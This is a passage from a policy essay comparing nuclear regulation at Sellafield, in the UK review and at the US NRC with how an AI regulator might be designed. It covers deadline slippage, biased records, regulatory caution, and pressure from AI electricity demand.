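Hatz repeats two warnings from earlier researchers that apply to Sellafield: nobody can rerun history to see what a different policy would have done, and the historical record may be biased.

The evidence on clean-up deadlines comes from three buildings at Sellafield and from Hanford in the United States. The three buildings share a company, a regulator and a budget, so they are hardly independent cases. Even so, their deadlines slipped at very different rates, from 0.8 to 1.8 years for every year that passed. Hanford's date for high-level glassmaking slipped by about 1.3. Suppose that the American courts had really cut the delay by a third. Without them, the figure would have been about

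1.3 ÷ (2/3) ≈ 2.0

Nothing in the record rules this out, so the courts may have helped more than the missed deadlines suggest.

Sellafield is also famous because so much went wrong there. An old nuclear building that a company emptied on time would attract far fewer inquiries, so the published record may make emptying these buildings look harder than it usually is.

Much of that record comes from ONR and Sellafield Ltd describing their own work. Auditors and MPs are more willing to criticise, but they get many of their figures from the same organisations. The most believable statements are those that embarrass the speaker, such as Sellafield Ltd's admission that staff kept poor records in the silos.

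An AI regulator could collect better evidence than this by running a randomised experiment, which nobody could do with the silos. It could pick 20 of the 40 hospitals at random to practise every quarter without their triage tool, then compare how the two groups coped with the next outage.

### Is nuclear regulation too slow and costly to copy?

In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, Fingleton (2025) calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blames regulation for much of the country's relative decline. He argues that the system punishes failure but can't reward success, which makes regulators too cautious, and that it puts correct procedure ahead of good results. A single defence project can have up to six regulators, with none in charge.

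An AI regulator could easily develop the same habits, because an inspector is more likely to be blamed for approving a faulty update to a triage tool than for delaying a good one. If the inspector spends a year checking an update that would have fixed the tool, the patients harmed in the meantime may never find out that a fix was awaiting approval.

The mistakes of strict regulation may be on the safe side for a reactor nobody has built, but they are not for a decaying silo or a faulty tool already in use. Some people defend strict regulation by saying that its mistakes are at least safe ones. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a page on a fan wiki for the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the argument as saying that regulation usually prevents bad things but also prevents good ones.

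Fingleton's argument faces good objections, some of which he raises himself. He accepts that Britain's nuclear industry has an excellent safety record and that regulation is only one cause of delay. His report also doesn't directly cite the supporting evidence for its case studies, partly to let people speak openly, so outsiders can't easily check how much of the cost regulation caused. In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue that the government is relying on assumption in its drive to deregulate, playing down safety risks and ignoring cheaper alternatives to nuclear power.

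ONR has accepted much of the criticism. In S&P Global's *‘Real urgency' for increased regulatory certainty* (2026), ONR's chief nuclear inspector, Mike Finnerty, spoke of a "real urgency" to change. Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026) reports that ONR has also become the interim lead regulator for nuclear fission.

Ministers have also been slow. They accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, but the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 by September 2026 (Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). Some clarifications of how to define risk were more than 90 days late.

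Those definitions could matter at Sellafield, because Fingleton wants the government, rather than individual regulators, to decide how much risk is tolerable. In principle, ministers could then change the threshold so that a silo no longer counted as "intolerable", even with all its waste still inside. An AI regulator would need similar protection against anyone who tried to redefine a problem instead of fixing it.

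The objection that oversight is too burdensome is strongest against a rule that would make every AI update wait for approval. It is much weaker against keeping logs or practising how to work without the system, since neither delays anything.

### Is AI weakening nuclear regulation?

Other critics worry that nuclear regulators are becoming too lenient, partly because of AI. Heidy Khlaaf's *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy* (2023) describes how regulators could apply nuclear methods to AI. Two years later, Guerra and Khlaaf argued in a report for the AI Now Institute that the AI industry's demand for electricity was undermining those methods.

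Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of additional nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt, and developing one often takes 10 to 20 years. They think this mismatch puts pressure on regulators to hurry and to abandon established limits on radiation. They also object to using language models to write licensing documents, because writing them is how engineers are supposed to work out whether a plant is safe. The same objection applies to an AI supplier that uses a model to write its safety case.

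There is plenty of evidence of political pressure on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Executive orders in 2025 gave the White House budget office oversight of the NRC's rule-making and told the NRC to set shorter licensing timelines, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence*. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, July 2026) reports on a 553-page proposal to rewrite the licensing rules. In *Are pro-nuclear politics a threat to public safety?*, Fairley reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, wants to see "shovels go in the ground", and notes that Congress created the NRC in 1974 after a bias in favour of nuclear power had discredited its predecessor.

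The NRC also has fewer staff. One of its commissioners told Congress in May 2026 that it had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59, according to the Washington Examiner's *The man leading Trump’s nuclear renaissance* (2026). AI explains little of that directly, since the causes included government-wide buyouts and competition from private employers. Fingleton similarly lists data centres as only one reason to build reactors, along with energy security, climate targets and defence.

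Defenders of the American changes can point out that the October rule still requires applicants to prove they meet the NRC's safety requirements. The Center on Global Energy Policy argues that well-designed reforms can improve both efficiency and safety by directing effort where it matters most. In the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *How the Trump administration is reshaping nuclear oversight*, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane dismissed talk of new reactors as mostly hype. If she is right, weaker rules may do little harm for now, but they would still be in force when someone did build a reactor.

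It is too early to say whether reactors will become less safe. But the pressure on the NRC is a warning for anyone designing an AI regulator, because that regulator would oversee some of the same companies that now want reactors sooner. Those companies' customers might also press for leniency, since a hospital that depends on an AI tool has its own reasons to want its supplier regulated less strictly.
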